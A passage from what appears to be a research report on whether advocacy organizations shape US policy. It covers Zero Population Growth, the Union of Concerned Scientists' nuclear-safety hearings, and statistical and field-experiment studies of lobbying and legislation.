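Falling birth rates probably caused much of the loss in membership. Early in the 1970s American fertility fell to about replacement level, the roughly 2.1 children per woman needed for each generation to replace itself. Tillock noted that many people took this to mean the country had reached zero population growth. In fact, the baby-boom generation was so large that births would exceed deaths for decades, even without immigration. This was hard to explain in a slogan, and members who believed the goal had been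 met had no reason to renew.

ZPG could have claimed the fall as a success. Snell thinks the book and the group "surely played a role" in it. Barnett's second survey found that younger women in ZPG planned families they considered small enough to halt population growth, but women who already wanted small families may have been more likely to join. The timing also suggests a limited role, because ZPG had hardly begun recruiting by the 1970 census. The baby boom had ended by about 1964, and *Life* magazine expected that census to show the slowest growth since the Depression.

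The group also lost its best chance of a national policy. The commission had seemed to promise official backing for ZPG's aim, and in 1972 it published *Population and the American Future*, which, by Hoff's account, called for several moderate measures to bring zero growth sooner. Nixon immediately distanced himself from the report, especially its support for abortion rights, and used the occasion to drop ZPG's aim. He personally opposed abortion and was courting Catholic and culturally conservative voters that year.

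*Roe v. Wade*, decided in January 1973, gave members who had joined mainly for abortion reform most of what they wanted. It also galvanized a movement whose supporters found any talk of reducing population abhorrent. ZPG also declined because the wider environmental movement had peaked in about 1970 and 1971, as Downs's attention cycle would suggest, and because the many students who had joined on campus were graduating and moving away.

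Fear of coercion made the cause harder to defend. In its statement of goals, ZPG called for ending growth "by voluntary means", but Ehrlich had raised the possibility of compulsion, and a vocal minority of campaigners wanted compulsory sterilization. In 1972 the group fought a Hollywood film called *Z.P.G.*, about a totalitarian state that punishes childbirth with death. Critics also accused the movement of trying to limit births among racial minorities. Hoff considers that accusation mostly unfair, but ZPG was badly placed to answer it because it had almost no minority members. China's one-child policy, which began in 1979, added to the stigma, though it came too late to explain the loss of members.

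Immigration also divided the movement. As American families shrank, immigrants accounted for a larger share of population growth, so campaigners had to seek lower immigration or accept continued growth. In the 1970s, ZPG sought lower immigration through stricter control of both legal and illegal entry. Some campaigners thought ZPG's overall goals were too timid. Don Mann founded a rival group, Negative Population Growth, in 1972 to seek a reduction in population, and it now wants immigration cut to between 100,000 and 200,000 people a year.

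Other supporters feared that the cause would look racist, and environmental groups had the most to lose. The Sierra Club, which had co-published *The Population Bomb*, adopted a population policy in May 1969 and a resolution sponsored by ZPG in June 1970. The resolution is one of the few ZPG texts that can be shown to have been adopted, though by a private club. In 1998 the club's members voted to remain neutral on immigration. Roy Beck and Leon Kolankiewicz, who favour lower immigration, describe a "virtual abandonment" of population stabilization by national environmental groups in *The Environmental Movement's Retreat from Advocating U.S. Population Stabilization (1970–1998)* (2000). Hoff likewise attributes the retreat to the anti-immigration stigma. ZPG had also changed course by 2003, when Snell reported that it took no position on immigration.

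### Population Connection

ZPG moved its headquarters from Palo Alto, California, to Washington in 1974, partly to make lobbying easier. By then it had lost most of its members, and both 1970 laws were years old. It had lobbied before the move, but it had a full-time presence in the capital only after population had stopped being a leading political issue.

ZPG's educational work lasted longer. In 1972 the group helped to make *World Population!*, a short film in which each dot on a map represents a million people. Later versions have had millions of views online. In 1975 the group started a program for schools, which it says had the support of policymakers and teachers' associations (Population Connection, 2025). ZPG changed its name to Population Connection in 2002. Snell attributes the change to the old name's negative associations, and says that, to appeal to more people, the group had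 also become less specific about a two-child limit.

The organization recovered from its 1975 low. Population Connection's *PopEd in WI, 2019* (2019) claims more than 40,000 members, while the web page *Capitol Hill Days* says over 30,000 individuals fund the group. The two pages may count different things, but either figure is close to the 1971 peak. Revenue was about $14.9 million in 2021. The main organization is a 501(c)(3). It lobbies Congress through an affiliated Action Fund and a political action committee, according to InfluenceWatch's critical profile, *Population Connection*.

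Much of its present advocacy concerns access to contraception and abortion. It supports funding for family planning abroad and for Title X, the domestic program that Congress created in the 1970 act. ZPG probably did little to pass that act, but its successor has had decades to defend it. Crediting the group with protecting Title X would require evidence that its lobbying prevented a particular cut.

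## Comparison case: the Union of Concerned Scientists, founded without a book

The Environmental Defense Fund (EDF), Nader's groups and Zero Population Growth all had a risk book in their early history, so those cases can't show whether an organization needs one. The Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS) grew out of a faculty statement at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Within three years it was using scientists and a legal procedure to challenge a federal agency, much as EDF had done over DDT. The agency was the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which promoted nuclear power and decided which reactors were safe enough to license.

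The comparison is imperfect because nuclear power had risk books of its own. According to *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission on Nuclear Reactor Safety*, a sympathetic book chapter from about 1974, two scientists at an AEC laboratory published popular attacks on the radioactivity that reactors release in normal operation. The AEC proposed stricter limits in 1971. UCS may have benefited from the worry these books caused, but it did not form around them and addressed a different danger.

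### The faculty statement

In 1968 students at MIT called for a research strike. EBSCO's *Union of Concerned Scientists Is Founded* describes how the physicist Kurt Gottfried rewrote their statement so that senior professors might accept it. He thought it caught on because of the Vietnam War, President Johnson's plan for an anti-missile system and Nixon's election. Fifty senior faculty members, including the heads of the biology, chemistry and physics departments, signed it that December, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Founding Document* (1968).

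The statement warned that the misuse of science threatened human existence, a warning as alarming as any in a risk book. But its first readers were colleagues who could meet the same week, so UCS fits Jenkins's theory about people who are already organized even better than EDF does. UCS helped call the research stoppage of 4 March 1969, so it existed before the stoppage took place. CAI's *MIT Marks 50th Anniversary of Protest that Launched Union of Concerned Scientists* (2019) describes two days of talks by speakers such as Noam Chomsky and Howard Zinn.

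Student activism faded, but a core of UCS members kept working. They wrote popular explanations of the technical case against new missiles and against chemical and biological weapons, and then studied air pollution in Boston.

### A notice in the Federal Register

In the spring of 1971 Daniel Ford, who had graduated in economics from Harvard a year earlier, was comparing the costs and benefits of different ways to generate electricity. He noticed an AEC announcement in the *Federal Register*, the government's journal of official notices. The announcement gave the public thirty days to request a hearing on the licence for Pilgrim, a new reactor in Plymouth, Massachusetts.

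Ford wrote to the Boston newspapers, and a reporter put him in touch with James MacKenzie, the physicist who chaired UCS. The group agreed to intervene, which meant taking part as a full party throughout the case, and asked Ford to organize the work. It filed its petition a few hours before the deadline. Like EDF, UCS used an existing procedure.

A Chicago group that was fighting other reactors then told UCS about failed tests of emergency cooling. A reactor's core contains about a hundred tons of uranium, and water flowing through it carries the heat away. If a pipe breaks and the water escapes, the chain reaction stops, but the radioactive material in the fuel still gives off enough heat to melt the core. To prevent that, the emergency system has to flood the core again within about a minute.

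Engineers had designed these systems almost entirely from simplified computer calculations. In late 1970, an AEC test station in Idaho checked the calculations on a small model, and escaping steam swept the emergency water out through the broken pipe. The model was too unrealistic to prove that full-size systems would fail, but the computer programs had predicted the wrong result, and the AEC relied on similar programs to judge real reactors.

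UCS published a report on the tests in July 1971. It scaled up a 1957 AEC study to estimate that an accident could kill people 75 miles downwind. NBC and CBS covered the report the evening it was released. The report was a public warning much like a risk book's, but UCS already existed and wrote the warning itself.

By then the AEC had adopted interim criteria for emergency cooling, which every reactor operating or awaiting a licence could meet. UCS published a critique in October. The criteria assumed that fuel rods would keep their shape during an accident. But at Oak Ridge, an AEC laboratory in Tennessee, rods had swollen and burst hundreds of degrees below the maximum permitted temperature.

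### Documents and cross-examination

The book chapter attributes the AEC's decision to hold a national hearing to the licensing case for Indian Point 2, a reactor on the Hudson River. Ford questioned witnesses in that case in November 1971, and in December the hearing board told the AEC that it had serious questions about the criteria. But the AEC had already begun the national proceeding on 30 November, according to the D.C. Circuit's *Nader v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1975). The board's doubts may have been obvious by then, but opponents were also raising the issue in other states, and the AEC wanted to deal with it in a single proceeding.

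The hearing opened in January 1972 before a board of AEC employees. Ford and Kendall (1974) list the participants as the AEC's regulatory staff, the four American reactor manufacturers, eighteen utilities and a coalition of sixty citizens' groups. UCS provided the coalition's technical expertise. Henry Kendall, an MIT physics professor, did the analysis, and Ford and the coalition's lawyer, Myron Cherry, questioned the witnesses.

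The coalition could not subpoena people or documents. The AEC's expert safety panel did not want to testify and wrote in *ACRS Participation in Rule-Making Hearing* (1972) that the public should receive its advice only as written consensus reports. But when the AEC faced a lawsuit under the Freedom of Information Act, it released most of the staff memos Cherry had demanded. Other papers arrived in unmarked envelopes. An AEC lawyer accidentally gave Ford a list of hints for witnesses, the tenth of which was "Never disagree with established policy."

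The coalition got much of its best material through a legal threat rather than from leaks. In one memo, written four weeks before the AEC adopted the criteria, the AEC official Morris Rosen and his deputy, Robert Colmar, warned that nobody could predict the cooling systems' performance well enough to provide a clear basis for licensing.

Cross-examination let the coalition turn these private doubts into public testimony. Cherry asked whether any member of the task force behind the criteria could not personally support its testimony, and Norman Lauben reluctantly raised his hand. The task force's chairman disagreed with Lauben but admitted that Lauben understood the issue better than he did. An Oak Ridge metallurgist, P. L. Rittenhouse, said that many colleagues shared his reservations. When the questioners challenged him, he read out 28 names.

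Milton Shaw, who ran the AEC's reactor development, did worst. He insisted that the criteria were adequate and that he had written his own testimony, but when Ford asked which documents he had consulted on a heat-transfer calculation, he could not recall any. The trade newsletter *Nucleonics Week* reported that the coalition had "verbally floored" him.

Some of the insiders seem to have suffered for their candour. Rosen lost his post in January 1972, before he testified, and later left the AEC. Curtis Haire, who managed safety research in Idaho, testified that Shaw's office had inhibited open discussion of safety. His employer later moved him to another job but denied that this was a reprisal.

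### What the hearing changed

In autumn 1972, while the hearing was still going on, the AEC told its local boards to ignore the cooling issue and proceed with licences for seventeen plants. Kendall concluded that the hearing had mainly served to keep the question out of local cases while the industry expanded. DDT had also stayed on sale throughout its hearing, but EDF eventually won that case.

UCS had argued that the AEC had no basis for licensing water-cooled reactors at all, but on 28 December 1973 the commissioners adopted only slightly stricter criteria, essentially the ones their staff had proposed a year earlier. Kendall had called the staff's changes largely "cosmetic". The staff thought some reactors might have to cut power by up to 20 percent until they improved their cooling systems, though others doubted it.

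The decision on DDT went to a new agency with no past policy on it to defend, while the decision on reactors stayed with the AEC. The AEC had adopted the original criteria and still promoted nuclear power, although its chairman had changed twice since then. This difference in who decided probably explains more of the difference in results than the lack of a book does, since UCS also had scientists, documents and national publicity.

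The hearing may have had more effect on how the AEC was run. Dixy Lee Ray, who became its chairman in 1973, took responsibility for conventional reactor safety research away from Shaw that May and soon demanded his resignation. Senator Howard Baker, whose state included Oak Ridge, had proposed a similar change a year earlier. UCS and its allies had supplied much of the public evidence against Shaw, but Ray's appointment and Baker's local interest also mattered.

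### The 1974 act

President Gerald Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act, which abolished the AEC, on 11 October 1974, and the successor agencies opened on 19 January 1975 (Wellock and Boyle 2025, *Atomic Fission*). The Energy Research and Development Administration took over research, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over licensing. UCS had criticized the AEC for doing both, and Daniel Ford had made the same criticism under oath in August 1972.

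The order of events is compatible with UCS having helped to bring about the split.

| Date | Plans for the AEC | UCS at the time |
|---|---|---|
| March 1971 | Nixon proposes moving control of AEC research policy and funds to a new department, leaving the AEC otherwise unchanged | Had not yet taken up reactor safety |
| June 1973 | Nixon proposes separate agencies for research and licensing | Its national hearing was almost over |
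| November 1973 | Nixon asks Congress to pass this part of his energy plans first | Awaiting the AEC's decision on cooling |
| December 1973 | A Senate committee holds hearings on the bill | Daniel Ford testifies |

But the Senate Committee on Government Operations' *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* (1974) attributes the differences between the 1971 and 1973 plans to the growing importance of energy research, not to reactor safety. The oil shortage then made the bill urgent. Administration witnesses stressed a five-year, $10 billion research program and the need for an agency to run it. The president, his budget director and the AEC's chairman supported the bill, and the committee approved it 10 to 0. Congress would probably have passed some version of it without UCS.

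UCS has a better claim to some credit for the safety provisions. The committee described the split as a response to "growing criticism" of the AEC's conflicting duties. The budget office, in the White House's *Enrolled Bill H.R. 11510* (1974), called the split "a reform long sought by many groups", without naming any. Environmental and citizen groups told the senators that the new regulator needed adequate powers. The committee then gave the regulator its own safety research office and required it to share technical reports with citizen groups. In a report from Abraham Ribicoff, the senator who had held the car-safety hearings, the committee said these changes responded to suggestions from both sides.

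The research office stayed in the final act. The budget office's summary of the act does not mention the help for citizen groups. The senators also had safety worries that did not come from the cooling hearing, particularly that terrorists might steal plutonium and build a bomb. UCS was one of several groups asking for stronger regulation, and proving that UCS changed the text would require evidence from Ribicoff's staff about whose suggestions they used.

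### Nader's lawsuit

Nader had followed the issue since late 1971 but held back until he had studied it. In January 1973 he began working with UCS and then promoted its arguments at press conferences and on television. He and Friends of the Earth also sued to stop twenty plants, as Environmental Law Reporter's *Injunction Sought Against Operation of Twenty Nuclear Power Plants* (1973) describes. UCS was not a plaintiff, but the suit relied on the doubts the hearing had exposed, and Cherry worked on the case.

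A trial court dismissed the suit, partly because the plaintiffs had not gone to the AEC first. They then petitioned the AEC, which refused to shut down the plants or reduce their power. The NRC had replaced the AEC by the time the D.C. Circuit reviewed that refusal on 30 May 1975. The court considered whether a reactor that met the interim criteria also met an earlier AEC rule requiring "abundant emergency core cooling".

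The D.C. Circuit ruled for the AEC because the law required "reasonable assurance" of safety, not a guarantee, and the AEC had found that the criteria provided it. The judges added that if critical testimony were enough to shut reactors, an agency could hardly review its standards without risking the closure of every plant it had licensed. They also criticized the petitioners for not taking part in the hearings on cooling standards and then trying to reopen the result. The ruling left all twenty plants free to operate.

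Four years earlier, the same court had forced the government to begin proceedings against DDT, but the pesticide law required that step, which did not take DDT off the market. Nader was asking judges to shut plants or reduce their power output because of doubts about their safety, and no comparable rule required either measure.

### Credentials, money and members

UCS's scientific credentials helped it most by getting it into the laboratories. When Ford, Kendall and MacKenzie visited Oak Ridge in November 1971, they found that its scientists largely agreed with them. One of the laboratory's managers told Shaw that the group's technical work and "professional integrity" had justified the meeting, and confirmed that Kendall was using the laboratory's data properly. A few concerned readers of a book would probably not have been received this way.

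Credentials also helped Kendall get through nearly two weeks of hostile questioning without a serious setback. But Ford, who had only an economics degree, did much of the cross-examination. One board member called him an "instant expert", and the board later let him testify only on the passages he had written. Careful preparation could evidently make up for much of the expertise a questioner lacked, but it helped less when answering questions.

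Kendall told the hearing that many of the AEC's witnesses knew far more about reactors than he did, but he thought UCS could speak freely and they could not. His job at MIT did not depend on the AEC, and that independence may have mattered as much as his knowledge of physics. A popular book's many readers are independent too, but they can't check a heat-transfer calculation or question a witness about one.

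Kendall and Ford had spent about $200,000 on the campaign by the time of the book chapter and had raised a substantial part of it themselves. The Sierra Club and the Audubon Society helped cover the costs, acting as patrons in Walker's sense, but scientific organizations and fellow scientists were not among the main contributors. Kendall also missed most of the hearing because of his teaching and research.

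UCS was still working with a larger group after the act passed. *Union of Concerned Scientists Criticizes AEC Safety Report* (Gruss, 1974) describes a joint report in which UCS and the Sierra Club accused the AEC of seriously underestimating the danger of reactor accidents.

UCS had grown to 80,000 members and a staff of 130 in four cities by 2009, according to Physics Today's *In profile* (2009). Its membership was more than twice Zero Population Growth's 1971 peak, so a group can recruit on that scale without a founding book. The membership figure does not show UCS's budget or how much of it came from ordinary members, so UCS may still have relied on large donors.

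## Statistical studies of advocacy groups and federal lawmaking

The case histories cover only organizations that people still write about, so they can make organizing look more effective than it is. Suppose 20 of 100 risk books lead to an organization, and Congress later passes laws on the subjects of 4 of those 20 books and 16 of the other 80. Laws follow one book in five with or without an organization, so there is no sign that organizing helped. A historian who studies only the four successful groups will still find an alarming book, energetic founders and a law in each case.

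Nobody has a list of all the warnings that led to nothing, but sociologists have counted the American environmental movement's groups, protests and laws year by year, including years when Congress did little. They did not sort the groups by whether a book came first, so their results concern only the step from organization to law.

### Protests, polls and laws

Jon Agnone, a sociologist at the University of Washington, compared environmental protests reported in *The New York Times* with the environmental laws Congress passed between 1960 and 1998. According to *Where does our power originate?*, a Grist article by an advocate of protest, his 2007 paper found that each protest raised the likelihood of environmental legislation by 1.2 percent, and that a moderate amount of protest raised the yearly rate of new laws by 9.5 percent. The Climate Emergency Fund, which finances climate protest,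 was still citing the 1.2 percent figure in a literature review in April 2026.

The effect is small in practice. Johnson, Agnone and McCarthy (2006), in *Where and How Do Movements Matter?*, counted an average of about six environmental protests and eleven environmental laws a year between 1961 and 1990. At 1.2 percent each, an average year's protests would add less than one law, and many of the laws counted were minor.

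Public opinion complicates estimates of how protests affect lawmaking. If voters become more worried about pollution, more of them will march and more legislators will want to pass environmental laws, so protests could appear to work even if Congress ignored them. To account for this, Agnone built a yearly index of opinion from 64 poll readings and included it in a regression, which in effect compared years when the public was about equally concerned but the number of protests differed.

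The comparison depends on the accuracy of the index. Pollsters seldom asked about the environment before 1970, so the index is probably least reliable for the years after *Silent Spring*, when alarm was growing. If the polls missed a rise in concern, protest could still look more effective than it was.

Agnone's estimates also changed between versions. The University of Washington's *Research shows protests get action on the environment* (2004) describes an earlier analysis of 406 laws passed between 1960 and 1994, in which each protest increased the number of laws by about 2.2 percent, nearly twice the later figure. Public opinion had little effect in that analysis unless people were protesting. By 2007 he found that opinion had some influence of its own, though he still thought it worked best alongside protest.

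Ordinary politics mattered far more than either. In the 2004 analysis, a bill was more than 200 percent more likely to pass in a congressional election year. Matching that effect would take at least fifty protests, and the *Times* never reported more than 17 in a year between 1961 and 1990. Some of the election-year effect comes from the legislative calendar, since Congress tends to hold hearings in the first year of its two-year term and pass bills in the second.

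Agnone also found that working inside the system, through lobbying, petitions and lawsuits, had little effect. But newspapers are much more likely to report a march than a meeting with a senator's staff, and a count that misses most lobbying will tend to understate its effect. Johnson, Agnone and McCarthy give a similar warning about their own newspaper data. The evidence therefore doesn't support Grist's conclusion that the $150 million a year environmental groups and foundations spent on climate communications and advocacy would "not measurably influence U.S. policy".

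### Counting the organizations

Johnson's co-authors included McCarthy, the sociologist who, with Zald, described movements run by professionals. The team also counted organizations, finding 608 national environmental groups in a directory of associations and working out how many were active each year. They took 482 events from the *Times* and divided them into protests, such as marches, and institutional activity, such as lawsuits and press conferences. They then tested whether this activity predicted environmental hearings and laws in Congress the following year, allowing for public opinion, news coverage, air pollution, election years and party control.

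The 2006 estimates imply that 100 additional organizations were associated with 33 to 48 percent more hearings the next year, or roughly 20 to 30 more.

An extra 100 organizations were associated with about 18 percent more laws, but the association disappeared when the researchers controlled for the number of hearings in the previous year. Ten extra hearings were associated with about 20 percent more laws the next year. Organizations could still have affected laws, because if groups obtain hearings and hearings lead to laws, comparing years with equal numbers of hearings leaves out the groups' main route to success. The researchers therefore suggest that organizations influence laws indirectly.

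The published paper, *Movement organizations, synergistic tactics and environmental public policy* (Johnson, Agnone and McCarthy, 2010), reports one possible direct effect. The movement seemed to influence the passage of laws only when both protest and institutional activity were high. The working paper interprets this as a radical fringe making officials more willing to deal with moderates. But the data record kinds of activity, not how radical the demands were, and the same group might both organize a march and file a lawsuit.

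These numbers are limited evidence. The study has only 30 annual observations, and its fullest models contain ten explanatory factors. The number of organizations grew from 92 to 503 over the period, and its correlation with the previous year's hearings was 0.83, so the effects of the two are very hard to separate. The models also do not account for the passage of time, so anything else that grew steadily over those decades, such as the size of congressional staffs, might produce a similar result. In the fullest models, greater public concern is even associated with fewer laws, an implausible result that suggests the method could not cleanly separate factors that rose together.

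In 2008, Johnson studied whether the variety of groups mattered as well as the number. He reports in *Environmental Movements* that the movement's size had a strong effect on hearings but no significant direct effect on laws, while a wider range of issues and tactics was associated with more of both. In *Organizational Diversity, Vitality and Outcomes in the Civil Rights Movement*, Olzak and Ryo (2007) similarly found that black civil rights organizations were more likely to get the policies they wanted when they used a greater variety of tactics.

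If that is right, a new group that works differently from existing ones may be more useful than another of the same kind. EDF would be a good example, since it brought lawsuits when the National Audubon Society would not. But Olzak and Ryo also found that tactical variety depended largely on the number of groups, their resources and the number of protests, so variety may partly be a sign that a movement is already large and well funded.

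### Where the results conflict

Susan Olzak and Sarah Soule (2009) studied the same years as Johnson, Agnone and McCarthy and found that protest had no direct effect on legislation, though institutional activity raised the rate of hearings. They also analysed major laws separately, which partly answers the objection that a simple count gives a minor amendment the same weight as the Clean Air Act. Party strength in Congress affected the rate of major laws but not of environmental laws as a whole. Recent legislation made further laws less likely, perhaps because Congress had already dealt with the most pressing demands.

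*Friends or Foes?* (2016) tracks more than 12,000 individual environmental bills from 1973 to 1996, instead of yearly totals. Most would have failed, since Congress passes only a small share of the bills introduced. Bills became law faster when there were more environmental lobbying organizations, but protest by a sponsor's constituents made no difference. Bills also did better when their sponsors had environmental voting records near the middle of Congress.

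| Study | Coverage | Hearings | Laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agnone (2007) | Yearly totals, 1960–1998 | – | More with protest; little effect of inside work |
| Johnson (2008) | National environmental groups | More with a larger or more varied movement | More with a varied movement; no direct effect of size |
| Olzak and Soule (2009) | 1961–1990 | More with institutional activity | No direct effect of protest |
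| Johnson and colleagues (2010) | Yearly totals, 1961–1990 | More with all types of activity, especially more groups | Direct effect only when protest and institutional activity are both high |
| *Friends or Foes?* (2016) | Over 12,000 bills, 1973–1996 | – | Faster with more lobbying groups; no effect of constituents' protest |

In the studies that looked at hearings, more organized activity went with more hearings. Their findings on laws conflict, even though they cover the same movement in overlapping decades. Agnone credits protest and doubts the effect of inside work, while *Friends or Foes?* finds roughly the reverse. The difference may come partly from the units of analysis, since a national demonstration could affect Congress as a whole without helping any particular bill. The study of individual bills seems the better guide to whether lobbying helps, because it compares the successes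 with thousands of failures. However, its result concerns speed, and the bills in it already had a sponsor.

None of these studies would have recorded EDF's best-known victory, because the DDT order was not a law. They would also have missed that the General Motors scandal probably strengthened the car-safety act. In a 2004 review of research on American advocacy organizations, Andrews and Edwards list five kinds of influence: setting the agenda, gaining access to decisions, winning favourable policies, shaping how officials carry them out, and changing institutions' priorities over the long term. Counts of hearings and laws capture agenda setting and some of the policy wins. A group that spends twenty years protecting a statute from repeal would look ineffective in this research.

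### Beyond the environment

Sociologists probably chose to study the environmental movement because it was large and Congress passed many environmental laws. Johnson, Agnone and McCarthy acknowledge that they studied a period of extremely high mobilization. The choice of movement therefore also creates a selection problem.

In 2002, Paul Burstein and April Linton reviewed tests of political organizations' influence on policy published in leading political science and sociology journals from 1990 to 2000. They found that these organizations, including parties, affected policy no more than about half the time. Burstein had argued that legislators mainly follow public opinion. If so, organizations should appear less influential once researchers account for opinion, but the review found no evidence of this, as Johnson and colleagues note. That is mildly encouraging for advocacy groups, though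 the finding is only as reliable as the opinion measures in the studies reviewed.

A later review found a similar result. In *Testing Theories about Advocacy and Public Policy*, Burstein (2019) examined every test of a theory of advocacy published in 25 journals between 2000 and 2018. The tests covered 19 theories, most of which predicted that advocacy would influence policy through politicians' concern about elections. The predictions fitted the data just over half the time, and the true share is lower if journals prefer positive results. Burstein complained that researchers rarely tested competing theories against each other, so a successful prediction often did little to show which explanation was right.

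Researchers mostly study issues that are already prominent, and neither review could correct for that. In *American Public Opinion, Advocacy, and Policy in Congress* (2014), Burstein instead took a random sample of policy proposals before Congress. Most of them attracted so little political activity that neither the public nor organized groups could have had much influence. The public could get what it wanted, but mainly on the few issues it noticed. The evidence on hearings is therefore more important than it might seem, because getting Congress to pay any attention to an obscure danger may be much of the difficulty. A bestselling book could help with that as much as an organization could.

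*Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), by Frank Baumgartner and his colleagues, followed 98 issues for up to four years each. The issues, many of them obscure, were those that a sample of Washington lobbyists said they had been working on most recently. Policy had not changed on about six in ten by the end. When it did change, it usually changed substantially.

The resources on each side predicted the outcome poorly. The side with more money, staff and campaign contributions did only slightly better than its opponents. Money could still matter, since wealthy organizations were often on both sides of an issue, which would hide the effect of their spending. Existing policy may also reflect earlier victories by the groups with the most resources, which would then mostly need to defend it. Every issue in the sample had at least one lobbyist, so the study cannot show what happens to a cause that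 has none.

Because the status quo is strong, a group that wants a new ban should expect to lose over any four-year period, and an early defeat is weak evidence about its competence. A group defending an existing law starts with a large advantage. Title X, which Population Connection supports, has lasted more than fifty years, but Baumgartner's evidence suggests that many programs would survive that long with much weaker defenders.

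### Which came first

Even a perfect count of groups and laws would not show which caused the other, because people also form organizations when a law already looks likely. Founders don't want to waste their time and donors like to back causes that can win, so both have a reason to act when a bill is moving through Congress.

Researchers usually try to rule out reverse causation by comparing advocacy activity in one year with laws passed in the next. A law can't have caused groups to form before it passed, but the prospect of the law could have. For instance, a regression with a one-year delay could lead researchers to attribute the family planning act of 1970 partly to Zero Population Growth, although most of the work on the act came before the group.

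Laws can also affect groups over longer periods, as Walker found with organizations for the elderly after 1965. The design of a legislature may matter too. *Legislature Size and Interest Mobilization* examines states that cut their number of legislators and finds mixed results. Organized interests increased after Illinois made its cut, but the state had also changed its voting system, which may explain the increase. A count of groups therefore partly reflects how much opportunity the political system offers them.

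A third factor may sometimes produce both the group and the law. Johnson and Scott Frickel found that different parts of the environmental movement responded to different kinds of environmental damage. A visible increase in damage could therefore independently lead people to found organizations and Congress to pass laws.

Some of these biases work against the organizations. People also join groups when they expect to lose, for instance after an election brings in a hostile government. Membership would then be highest when laws were least likely, and a simple comparison of membership with laws passed would make the groups look useless or even harmful.

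Controlling for public opinion can also hide some of what groups achieve. Amenta et al. (2010) treat opinion as separate from movements and as another possible influence on policy. But movements try to change opinion, and Petrow, a political scientist at the University of Nebraska at Omaha, found that liberal movements taken together affected both public opinion and the ideological direction of votes in Congress. If a group persuades the public and the public persuades Congress, the group's effect won't show up in a model that holds opinion constant. If researchers leave opinion out, they will credit the group with every change in opinion, including those it had nothing to do with.

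Comparing politicians with one another avoids some of these difficulties, because a change in the national mood should affect all of them. In a German study by Schürmann (2023), as described by the Climate Emergency Fund, legislators whose districts had more Fridays for Future protests (the school climate strikes) posted about climate change more often on Facebook and did more parliamentary work on it. Local opinion could still explain some of the difference, since protests are easier to organize where people already care about the climate. The outcome was again attention, and a politician risks much less by posting on Facebook or giving a speech than by voting for a costly law.

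## Experiments on whether lobbying changes what lawmakers do

Suppose a lobbyist visits 40 legislators and 30 of them vote for her bill, while half of those she did not visit do. Her visits may have won some votes, or she may have visited legislators who already liked the bill. The yearly counts of groups and laws have a similar problem.

Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing at random which legislators a group contacts. Sympathetic members are then no more likely to be contacted than others, so the contacted and uncontacted legislators should be alike on average, including in ways that nobody measured. If they vote differently, either the contact caused the difference or the two sets of legislators happened to differ from the start. A 95 percent confidence interval gives the range of effects reasonably compatible with the results. If that range includes zero, the contact may have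 had no effect.

*Field Experiments on Voter Mobilization* (Gerber and Green, 2016) describes how political scientists increasingly use field experiments. Most of these experiments study voters, and only a handful have tested what influences legislators.

### Messages from constituents

The communication researcher Daniel Bergan ran an early trial with a New Hampshire coalition that wanted smoke-free workplaces. According to Porter Magee (2020), in *Experiments in Advocacy*, Bergan randomly divided 120 of the state's legislators into two groups. The coalition's software directed supporters' emails to only one group. Bergan's 2009 paper reported a significant effect on two pivotal votes. *Writing Your Representatives*, an essay on whether contacting legislators is worth the effort, puts the effect at 20 percentage points, from an average of three emails per legislator.

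An effect that large would be remarkable for three emails, but the trial was too small to measure it precisely. If each group had 60 members and half of them favoured the bill anyway, a simple comparison would have a margin of error of about 18 points, giving an interval from about 2 to 38 points.

In 2011 Bergan and Richard Cole tested telephone calls in Michigan, where a health alliance was campaigning for a bill requiring every school district to adopt an anti-bullying policy. *Call Your Legislator* (Bergan and Cole 2015) reports that they grouped legislators by chamber, party, earlier support for such bills and other factors, then randomly assigned them to receive calls or to a control group. A consulting firm telephoned constituents, described the bill and offered to connect them to their legislator immediately. The firm aimed for 22, 33 or 65 calls to each targeted legislator over two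 weeks, and none to the control group.

*Constituent contacts can influence how legislators vote* (Bergan, 2015) reports that constituents' calls to state legislators raised support for a bill in the final vote by 11 to 12 percentage points. Legislators who got more calls were no more likely to support the bill than those who got fewer. Bergan suggested that state legislators hear from so few constituents on most issues that a handful of calls may be enough to influence their votes.

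The Michigan trial covered 148 legislators, so its estimate is also uncertain. With two equal groups and four in five members in favour, a simple comparison would have a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. Sorting the legislators beforehand probably reduced that margin, but the true effect could still be slight or nearly twice the estimate. Small trials that reach statistical significance also tend to overestimate effects, because only a large estimate can be significant in a small sample. Bergan expected smaller effects on issues that are more publicized and polarizing than bullying.

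Email may also have become less effective since the New Hampshire trial. The Public Affairs Council's *High-Volume Messaging ‘No Longer Works’* summarizes research by a political scientist who argues that mass messages are now so easy to send that legislators learn little from how many they receive. In New Hampshire, Citizens Count's *Want to influence votes in the NH House?* counted more than 170,000 online sign-ins for House hearings in 2025 and found that they seemed to make no difference to most bills. Those figures don't come from an experiment, and a sign-in is probably easier to ignore than a letter from a constituent, but they are a reason not to expect three emails to move 20 percent of legislators today.

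### Polls, staff briefings and lobbyists

Butler and Nickerson tested whether legislators respond to public opinion when somebody tells them what it is. In 2008 they surveyed 10,690 New Mexicans about the governor's spending proposals and gave a randomly chosen half of the legislature the results for their own districts. They reported in 2011 that those legislators were much more likely than the others to vote as their constituents wanted.

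In *Information Spillovers*, Coppock (2014) pointed out that legislators may have shared the results with colleagues who had not received them. Sharing would make the two groups vote more alike and hide part of the effect. He estimated that the full effect was almost twice as large. But Coppock (2016) reported in a correction that a coding error had made the results in two of the paper's figures wrong, so the larger estimate is not safe to use.

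A poll of this kind helps an advocacy group only in districts where voters agree with it, and could lose it votes elsewhere. It also helps only if legislators want to know what voters think. *Understanding and Reducing Bias among Political and Social Elites* (Kalla, 2018) reports a later field experiment in which most state legislators did not care about learning public opinion.

Zelizer (2018), in *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?*, tested briefings on policy research instead. He worked in an unnamed Southern legislature for a caucus, a group of legislators with a common interest, and met about 75 members, as he recalls in the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise*. The briefings raised cosponsorship of veterans' bills by about 5 percentage points, in a chamber where nearly 10 percent of members cosponsored such a bill on average. Cosponsors publicly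 add their names to a bill, which commits them less than a vote does.

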